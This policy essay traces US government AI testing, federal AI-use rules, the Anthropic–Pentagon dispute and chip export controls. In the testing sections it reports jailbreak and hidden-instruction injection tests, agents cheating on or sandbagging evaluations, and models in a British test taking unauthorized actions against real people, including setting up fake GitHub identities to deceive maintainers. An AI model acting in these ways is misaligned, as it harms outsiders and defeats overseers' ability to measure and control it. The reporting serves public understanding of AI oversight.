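EO 14110 required companies to report the results of their own tests. To check those results or look for dangers a company had missed, officials needed staff who could test models themselves. On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new part of NIST, to do this testing. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It has always needed a company's consent to test an unreleased model, and it has never had the power to block a release.

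### What an evaluation involves

To begin an evaluation, the company gives government testers access to a model before customers can use it, ideally in a version with the safeguards weakened or switched off. If a model refuses to answer a question about a toxin, the testers learn something about its safeguards but not whether the model could answer without them.

| Subject | A typical test | The worry behind it |
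|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text | The model could help attack real networks |
| Biology and chemistry | Answer questions about laboratory work, or help novices with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure | The model could help someone make a weapon |
| Autonomy | Finish long programming or AI research tasks without human help | The model could act for long periods without supervision, or speed up AI development |
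| Safeguards | Respond to prompts written to get around its refusals | Users could unlock abilities that the company meant to block |

For the longer tasks, testers connect the model to software that lets it run commands and see the results. They compare its score with those of other models and, where they can, of human experts. A model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

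The most direct way to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon is to measure "uplift", or how much better people do with the model than without it. In these trials, one group of novices gets the model, another gets only a search engine, and the testers compare their work. Such trials are slow and expensive. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft the center published for comment on 24 November, is about this kind of evaluation.

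A company's own red-teaming uses many of the same methods as government testing, but the company chooses what to test and has a financial stake in the results. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge and give competing companies' models the same tasks. But they usually have less time with a model than its developers do and know much less about it.

A company also doesn't need the center's approval to release a model, even one that tests badly. After a bad result, the center can tell the company, warn other agencies or publish its findings. Officials elsewhere in the government may have stronger powers, and they used one in June 2026.

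### The AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

Neither EO 14110 nor any statute created the institute. Trump's revocation of the order therefore did not abolish it, and a commerce secretary could rename or redirect it without asking Congress. In March 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, became its director, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety. The staff was small, but more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits joined a consortium to help with its research.

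On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute, together with its British counterpart, would suggest safety improvements. It did not publish the agreements.

The American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and compared it with models already on the market. They published their first joint report, on these tests, on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release.

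| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% matches the best human improvement | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

A second report, on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, came out on 18 December, 13 days after the model's full release. The model scored 45 percent on the same 40 hacking challenges and solved three cryptography problems that every other model tested had failed.

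These percentages look more exact than they are. Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges, o1-preview (the best comparison model) solved 14, and o1 solved 18. If the 40 are a fair sample of all such challenges, the standard error of a 35 percent score is

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.075

or about 7.5 percentage points. The gap of one challenge between Claude and o1-preview therefore means nothing, and o1's lead of four over its predecessor is suggestive at best. In biology the testers relied on questions about laboratory work, which say only indirectly whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

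The clearest finding was that most of the publicly known tricks the American testers tried got around Claude's refusals. Anthropic had already released the model when the public learned this, and neither report judged whether it should have.

The institute also wrote voluntary guidance for companies. Its main draft, from July 2024, was about preventing the misuse of large models. Among other things, it advised developers to predict how someone might misuse a model before building it, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk, and delay release until the risk was under control. A second draft, published on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, added detail on biology, hacking and open models.

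### A new name in June 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, and the administration kept the institute out of an international AI summit in Paris that month. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), officials were planning the name change by late May, and a draft press release gave the institute largely the same duties. The name Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June left out "safety". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported, but he kept the testing. FedScoop described the institute's primary role as "more or less the same".

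The center differs from the institute in its priorities and in its duties beyond testing. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists "demonstrable risks" as its focus, such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Autonomy, which the institute tested in 2024, is not on the list, although the wording leaves room for it. As well as testing American models, the center must study foreign ones for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

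The center's best-known publication under its second name, released on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models generally did better, especially at hacking and software engineering. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In a separate test, they hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models.

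The test with hidden instructions is useful to any business thinking of building on DeepSeek. The 94 percent figure matters less than it seems, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and strip out even much better safeguards. The center also counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. That was reasonable to measure, but it made the report part security test and part trade argument, and Lutnick used the report to tell people that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

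In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supported the agreements. It also reported that developers had a commercial motive to sign, because companies that sell to the government had begun to treat a developer's relationship with the center as a sign of whether its models were a safe choice.

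### Mythos and the order of June 2026

By then another part of the government had become interested. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic held back a general release and gave Mythos to a limited group of companies and organizations so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems before anyone hostile had a similar tool. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, describes growing concern in the administration that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

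Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but cancelled the signing. He signed a scaled-back version, EO 14409, without a ceremony on 2 June. It gives the government at most 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the earlier draft. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90 days as mandatory testing, while Gizmodo mentions only a longer window, so it is unclear whether Trump also dropped a legal requirement. Both describe a fight inside the White House over how far the order should go.

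Mythos probably prompted EO 14409, although the order does not mention it. The administration had spent 16 months removing rules on AI, but it became interested in testing within weeks of the model's appearance and wrote an order almost entirely about hacking. The order also gives selected "trusted partners" access before everyone else, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary framework in addition to the classified test of hacking ability. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, lend the government a covered model, and help officials choose the trusted partners. The loan can last up to 30 days before the model's release to trusted partners, not before its public release, as many news reports said. The partners then have exclusive access for a period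 that the order does not specify, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month to use a model.

EO 14409 moved the main responsibility for testing from Commerce to the security agencies. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute had chaired a task force on testing for national security that included the NSA. Under the order, the NSA makes the final decision on which models are covered, and the three agencies in charge of the test consult NIST's director as only one of several officials. The order does not mention CAISI. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the president had given a new group a job that CAISI was already doing.

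Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows more than NIST about breaking into computers and can build tests from methods that no developer has seen. But it is also an intelligence agency, and might prefer to keep a flaw that a model finds rather than have it fixed. Another of the three agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, protects civilian networks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that it had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump.

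The order also required officials to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. Such sharing makes the rest of the policy more useful, since finding flaws only helps if they are then fixed.

Finally, section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limits what officials can do under section 3 but leaves their powers under other laws intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a suit for government records, states that on 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control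 directive covering two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls restrict access by foreigners, but DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

The bureau first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for trusted partners, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to the complaint, nobody had previously used that export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. The effect on Anthropic's customers was the same as if the government had withdrawn a license.

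### The framework that nobody published

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Officials did not intend to publish the result, although the order classifies only the hacking test and the threshold for coverage. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes one official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The next day staff went over the text with invited companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), those left out, and foreign governments that might have hoped to be trusted partners, had to guess at its contents.

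Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

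The limit on employees is the most surprising part and potentially the most useful, because it covers a model's use inside the company, which rules tied to public release do not. But a limit that begins when the model is nearly finished comes after most of that use.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly asked the administration to cover all highly capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Both sell closed models, so they had an interest in burdening their rivals, but they were right that a dangerous model is more dangerous once anyone can download it. The exclusion matters little for Chinese models, because Alibaba and DeepSeek are unlikely to lend an unreleased model to the NSA, and American testers can download it the day it comes out. It matters more for an American developer that plans to publish a model's weights,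 since this is the one case where the government could get a month's warning and benefit from it. Some of these developers were unhappy too. Nolan found that smaller and open-source companies feared customers would prefer models that looked government-approved.

Critics with different politics disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stronger rules, objected that rules known only to the companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors lighter regulation, called the arrangement "de facto licensing" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, written for the Arms Control Association, was more positive, describing the June order as a turn toward caution.

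The AI testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported. Protect Democracy had asked four agencies for it on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Who runs the center

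The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation for the resignation. NIST's director has been the center's acting head since then.

In early June, about a week after Trump signed EO 14409, the Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Lutnick had already invited Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in the spring to manage the center with him. The plan in October was to move three of the center's senior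 officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The center got its third name at about the same time, after Trump's renaming order of 29 September. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the staff had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials. It puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, the same as in 2024 and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

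The story also states that the center has stopped publishing its research, which is a little too strong. The center's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, after the reported pause. The draft guidance on uplift came out two weeks after the story. Public reporting on how American models perform does seem to have disappeared, and members of Congress began asking about that in August.

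### Whether voluntary testing works

The case for voluntary testing is that companies will share their models, testers will find the dangers, companies will act on the findings, and testers will be free to report them. There is now some evidence for each of these claims.

Companies have mostly given the government access to their models. Five leading developers had signed agreements by May 2026, before the president had issued any order asking them to, and in June OpenAI asked for the center to be strengthened. Developers get free expert testing, and a good relationship with the government helps them sell their products. But they also know what happened to Anthropic on 12 June, and a developer that refuses access to its next model can't be sure the government will leave it alone. The high rate of cooperation since then is therefore weaker evidence that a truly voluntary system works.

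It is much less certain that the tests find what matters. The center's research blog, for example, has a post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. A model that looks up a published solution will seem more capable than it is, and one that recognizes a test and underperforms will seem less capable. Testers also need harder tests as models improve, because a test that models can already complete doesn't show how much more capable the next one is. On 2 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, as it is now called, announced that two OpenAI models had completed a simulated attack on the network of a company doing sensitive research (AFP, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

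Sometimes testers find a danger by accident. In July 2026, the British institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet for hacking evaluations and turned off some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They set up fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive people who maintained real software. The government test produced a valuable discovery but also harmed outsiders. Nolan reported that the researchers still did not fully understand why the models acted this way.

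The framework's timing is another weakness. OpenAI's researchers traced the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face back to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model got stuck on their tasks and began leaving one another notes. A review of a nearly finished model, 30 days before trusted partners receive it, could easily come after such behavior has begun. To catch it, the government would need access during development, or at least prompt reports of strange incidents.

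Companies do act on specific findings. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the center had found two new flaws in its ChatGPT agent. By combining them, an attacker could take control of a computer the agent was using, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic wrote that American and British testers had found ways around its safeguards against questions on biological weapons, and that one of these led it to redesign part of the system. Both companies had a reason to describe their cooperation favorably, but their accounts are believable because the details are specific and the flaws were embarrassing.

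A model that is dangerous because it is good at something customers will pay for is a harder case than a flaw engineers can fix in a day, which the company also wants fixed. There is no public record of a company giving up a release because of the center's results. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 and made changes in the summer of 2026, but it did so in talks with cabinet secretaries, shortly after the government had shut off a competitor's best models.

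The dispute is partly over independence the center never had. It has always belonged to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss, and Biden's White House could have pressured it too. Supporters of the new arrangement reasonably argue that a tiny office gains influence, and perhaps money, by being close to decision-makers. A test result may do more good if it reaches the president's cyber director than if it is posted on a web page.

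The White House now has several interests in the test results. It promotes American AI abroad, negotiates with the companies over releases, and has a long-running quarrel with Anthropic. Its officials could soften a finding about one company's model or exaggerate a finding about another's. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the testing "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still answer to the president, but a law could require it to publish its methods and an unclassified summary of each result.

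Outside evaluators have shown that this is practical. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts and published a long analysis on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack and the same day as OpenAI's own report. They depended on OpenAI for access, so they weren't fully independent either, but readers could compare the two accounts. There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has changed one of the center's findings, but nobody outside the government and the companies could tell as long as its results on American models stay private.

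## Rules for the government's own use of AI

A president can tell federal agencies how to use AI, but needs a company's cooperation to test its model. Biden's main rules for civilian agencies are in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum dated 28 March and usually called M-24-10. EO 14110 called for the memo, but the AI in Government Act of 2020 also required guidance of this kind, so a later president could rewrite it more easily than abolish it. The memo also bound independent regulators such as the FTC, which Biden's order had left out.

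### What M-24-10 required

The strictest rules applied to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses of AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organization that had a significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB presumed that 14 listed purposes were rights-impacting, including screening job applicants, and that another 14 were safety-impacting, including controlling dams.

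Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt nine minimum practices for safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, plus six more for rights-impacting AI, or stop using any AI that did not comply. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could extend the deadline by up to a year.

Every agency also had to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. This official could waive a practice for a particular system after finding, in writing, that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The same official was responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which is a conflict of interest, and publishing the waivers was the main check on it.

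Agencies also had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list theirs individually.

### A fraud model, step by step

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits wants a model to flag claims that look fraudulent. The Michigan system that senators heard about in March 2023 did this for unemployment claims, but a state ran it, and M-24-10 did not bind states. The federal agency would have had to go through these steps:

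1. **Classification.** OMB presumed that detecting fraud in government services was rights-impacting. The chief AI officer could decide otherwise, for example if caseworkers investigated each flagged claim from scratch and gave the model's score little weight.
2. **Impact assessment.** The agency records the expected benefits, the risks and the source of the data. Past fraud cases partly reflect whom investigators chose to look at, so a model trained on them may learn the investigators' habits.
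3. **Testing.** The agency tries the model in realistic conditions and compares its errors across demographic groups.
4. **Independent review.** Someone in the agency who did not help develop the model checks the results.
5. **Consultation.** The agency does not have to consult the people it is investigating, but it should consider asking civil society groups or outside experts.
6. **Monitoring.** Caseworkers learn not to defer to the score, and the agency reviews the model at least once a year.
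7. **Notice and appeal.** If the model's use leads to a denial, the agency tells the claimant and, where practicable, offers a human review. It can delay the notice during an active investigation. Claimants cannot opt out, because OMB exempted fraud detection from that requirement.

The testing step matters because fraud is rare. If 1 percent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that catches 90 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claims will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. It classifies about 95 percent of all claims correctly, but about 85 percent of the claims it flags are honest. A caseworker who knows only the 95 percent figure will trust the flags far too much.

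### Buying AI

Agencies had developed about half of the AI uses in an earlier inventory themselves, according to the official summary *AI in Action*. When they buy AI, they need the vendor's help to comply with M-24-10. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, specified what to put in the contracts. Vendors of rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI had to supply the information agencies needed for compliance and, where practicable, report serious incidents, generally within 72 hours.

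Vendors of generative AI for general use across an agency also had to mark realistic images, audio and video as AI-generated and hand over the results of red-teaming. The leading companies had promised similar things at the White House in 2023, but an agency could enforce these terms through a contract, even though the government had no power to impose them by regulation.

These generative AI terms applied to new solicitations from 23 March 2025, but Trump's OMB replaced the memo only 11 days later.

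### The replacements of April 2025

On 3 April 2025 OMB issued two memos. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), replaced M-24-10.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered uses | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | A single "high-impact" category |
| Exempting a listed use | Only the chief AI officer could decide, and had to report it to OMB | Another official can decide, and must notify the chief AI officer in writing |
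| Impact assessment and testing | Required | Kept, with a cost analysis and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
| Independent review | Required | Kept, as part of the assessment |
| Monitoring, training and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Comparing errors across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement; the assessment must address unlawful discrimination |
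| Telling people about adverse decisions involving AI | Required, with exceptions | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Opting out | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Dropped, except in some pilots |
| Public consultation | Affected communities, including underserved ones | A way for users and the public to give feedback |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
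| Waivers, chief AI officers and inventories | Required or allowed | Kept |

OMB still presumes that fraud detection is high-impact, so the benefits agency would still have to test its model and offer an appeal. But under M-25-21 it would not have to tell a claimant that AI contributed to the denial. Other laws may entitle her to notice of the denial itself, but she can't easily challenge a faulty score if she doesn't know it exists. This is the most serious loss in the new memo, and keeping the notice would have put little burden on agencies.

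Agencies had 365 days to adopt the new practices, so from April 2025 to April 2026 they had no binding deadline for either the old practices or the new ones.

OMB's purchasing memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), keeps several of the earlier protections. Vendors cannot train commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. Agencies must be able to test products with data the vendor hasn't seen, and must avoid depending on one supplier. OMB added a policy of buying American AI. It dropped the 72-hour incident reports and the special terms for generative AI, though it promised separate guides on generative AI and biometrics.

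### What the inventories show

Agencies reported a little over 700 AI uses in 2023. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 1,757 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, across 56 agencies. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from about 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a fifth of the increase in 2025. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the total reflected better reporting, new uses "and also NASA". Earlier counts were also unreliable. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined.

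AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally, counts 445 high-impact uses in 2025, about 12 percent of the total. For each safeguard it tracks, roughly seven in ten agencies reported nothing. The tally is not an audit, and an agency that left a field blank may still have applied the safeguard, but the public cannot use the inventories to check whether most agencies follow the rules.

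The high-impact label also depends on the agency's judgment. The FBI reported 27 uses that support law enforcement and labeled nine of them high-impact, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. Some of the other 18 may be trivial, but the agency first decides whether the label applies, and it has an interest in avoiding the extra work the label brings.

### How much changed for civilian agencies

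A White House fact sheet, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, said that the 2025 memos "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". Brookings takes the opposite view in the title of *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Federation of American Scientists is in between, finding similar elements in a more flexible system that leaves more to each agency.

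Brookings is mostly right that the administrative structure carried over from Biden to Trump. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, inventories, impact assessments and waivers, and they must still stop using any system that fails the minimum practices. One reason is that much of this predated Biden. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out that Trump's 2020 order had started the inventories. Both presidents also wanted agencies to use more AI.

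The changes mostly affect people subject to a decision, who lost the notice, the opt-out and the required comparison of errors between groups. In the White House's *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for slow adoption. But the uses reported in the inventories more than doubled in 2024, the year M-24-10 came out, so there is little support for his claim there.

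Among Biden's binding rules on AI, these probably changed least. NIST's risk framework had changed even less by August 2026, but it binds nobody.

### Military and intelligence uses

Neither pair of memos covers national security systems, the computers that agencies use for military and intelligence work. Biden dealt with those in his National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 and a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*.

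The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also barred them from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it.

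The framework classed other uses as "high-impact" and allowed them if agencies followed minimum practices like those in M-24-10. These uses included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action, and labeling someone a suspected terrorist. The framework did not ban autonomous weapons, and several of its prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful.

How far the framework still binds anyone in 2026 is uncertain. Revoking EO 14110 did not cancel the separate memorandum, but the revoking order also directed the national security adviser to review all of the Biden-era national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. In M-25-21, OMB listed three military and intelligence documents as examples of national security AI policies and left out Biden's memorandum. The list was not exhaustive, so the omission is only weak evidence that the memorandum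 no longer applies.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth directed his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

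On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The government's best argument is that voters, Congress and the courts can restrain the Pentagon, while an AI company answers mainly to its owners. A missile manufacturer doesn't choose the targets, and a commander needs to know that software will work during an operation.

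Anthropic could reply that it was only declining to sell a service for two purposes, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The word "lawful" also rules out less than it seems to. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it. Federal agencies have bought data on Americans' movements that they might have needed a warrant to demand.

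The government has a better claim than a vendor to decide what the government's own forces may do, so it has good reason to end a contract with a vendor whose terms it dislikes. That claim is a weak reason to bar the vendor's product from other contractors' work on the department's systems. The department needed to show a security risk to do that, and two courts have reached different results.

| Court | Ruling in 2026 | Result |
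|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, Northern District of California | August: a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech | For Anthropic |
| Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit | 25 September: the exclusion was lawful under a 2018 law on supply chain security | For the government, 2–1 |

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's concern about Anthropic's ability to influence its models. That concern is real, because a vendor that can update a model can change what the model refuses to do. But it applies to almost every AI vendor, and contracts can reduce it. M-25-22, for example, encourages civilian agencies to require notice of new features and a way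 to return to an earlier version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the company was weighing its options.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

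A win for Anthropic would lift the exclusion but would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. The department could still insist on "any lawful use" and choose a vendor that agrees. Only Congress could set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance that apply no matter which company gets the contract.

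## Chip export controls and agreements with other countries

An American president cannot tell a laboratory in Beijing how to test its models, so abroad the Biden administration relied on export controls, which limited who could get advanced chips, and on agreements with other governments. A company that breaks an export control can face criminal charges, while a government or company that ignored one of the agreements risked embarrassment at most.

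### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a license to send China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It planned to refuse most applications. Its stated reasons were mainly military. It said China could use such chips to design weapons and speed up decisions in battle, and also to monitor its own citizens.

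The rule covered chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because training a large model means linking thousands of them. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and links of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

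In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link test, which brought the A800 under control, and added a lower tier of restrictions that started at a score of 2,400 for most chips. It also required licenses for exports to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop dealers there from reselling chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H20 was slow at training models but had very fast memory, which made it good at running them once trained. This ability became more valuable when reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

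People worried about AI safety, including Jason Matheny and Dario Amodei in their 2023 testimony, also wanted chip export controls, but for safety rather than military reasons. Hardware is one of the few parts of AI that officials can count, and very few companies make it. Biden's last chip rule had both military and safety aims.

### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule created a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains, but allowed exceptions. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists the rule's three groups of countries.

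| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea | Largely free |
| Most of the world | About 120 | Capped |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others | Barred |

The usual cap for a country in the middle group was a total performance score of 790 million through 2027. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,824, so the cap allowed

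790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

or about half of what xAI had in a single cluster in September 2024. In practice the limit was looser. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count toward it, and a company that passed a security review could build beyond it. But the middle group included India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, whose governments had good reason to resent their place in it.

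The rule also included the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). A developer would have needed a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold from EO 14110. The rule covered weights because a thief who copies them no longer needs the chips that trained the model. Foreign customers could still have used the model over the internet, since that does not give them the weights. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could have moved weights to their own data centers in many other places if they met security standards.

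The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one. Restricting a model makes little sense if anyone can download a better one. But the open-weight exemption also allowed a developer to publish model weights that it could not legally have sent privately to a single customer in Singapore.

### Whether controlling chips controls the risk

BIS, as the bureau is known, wrote that its changes would create "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". The argument behind that phrase needs five premises:

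1. Dangerous AI takes large numbers of advanced chips.
2. The United States and its partners control the supply of those chips.
3. Officials can keep the chips from people they distrust.
4. People without the chips cannot get the same abilities in another way.
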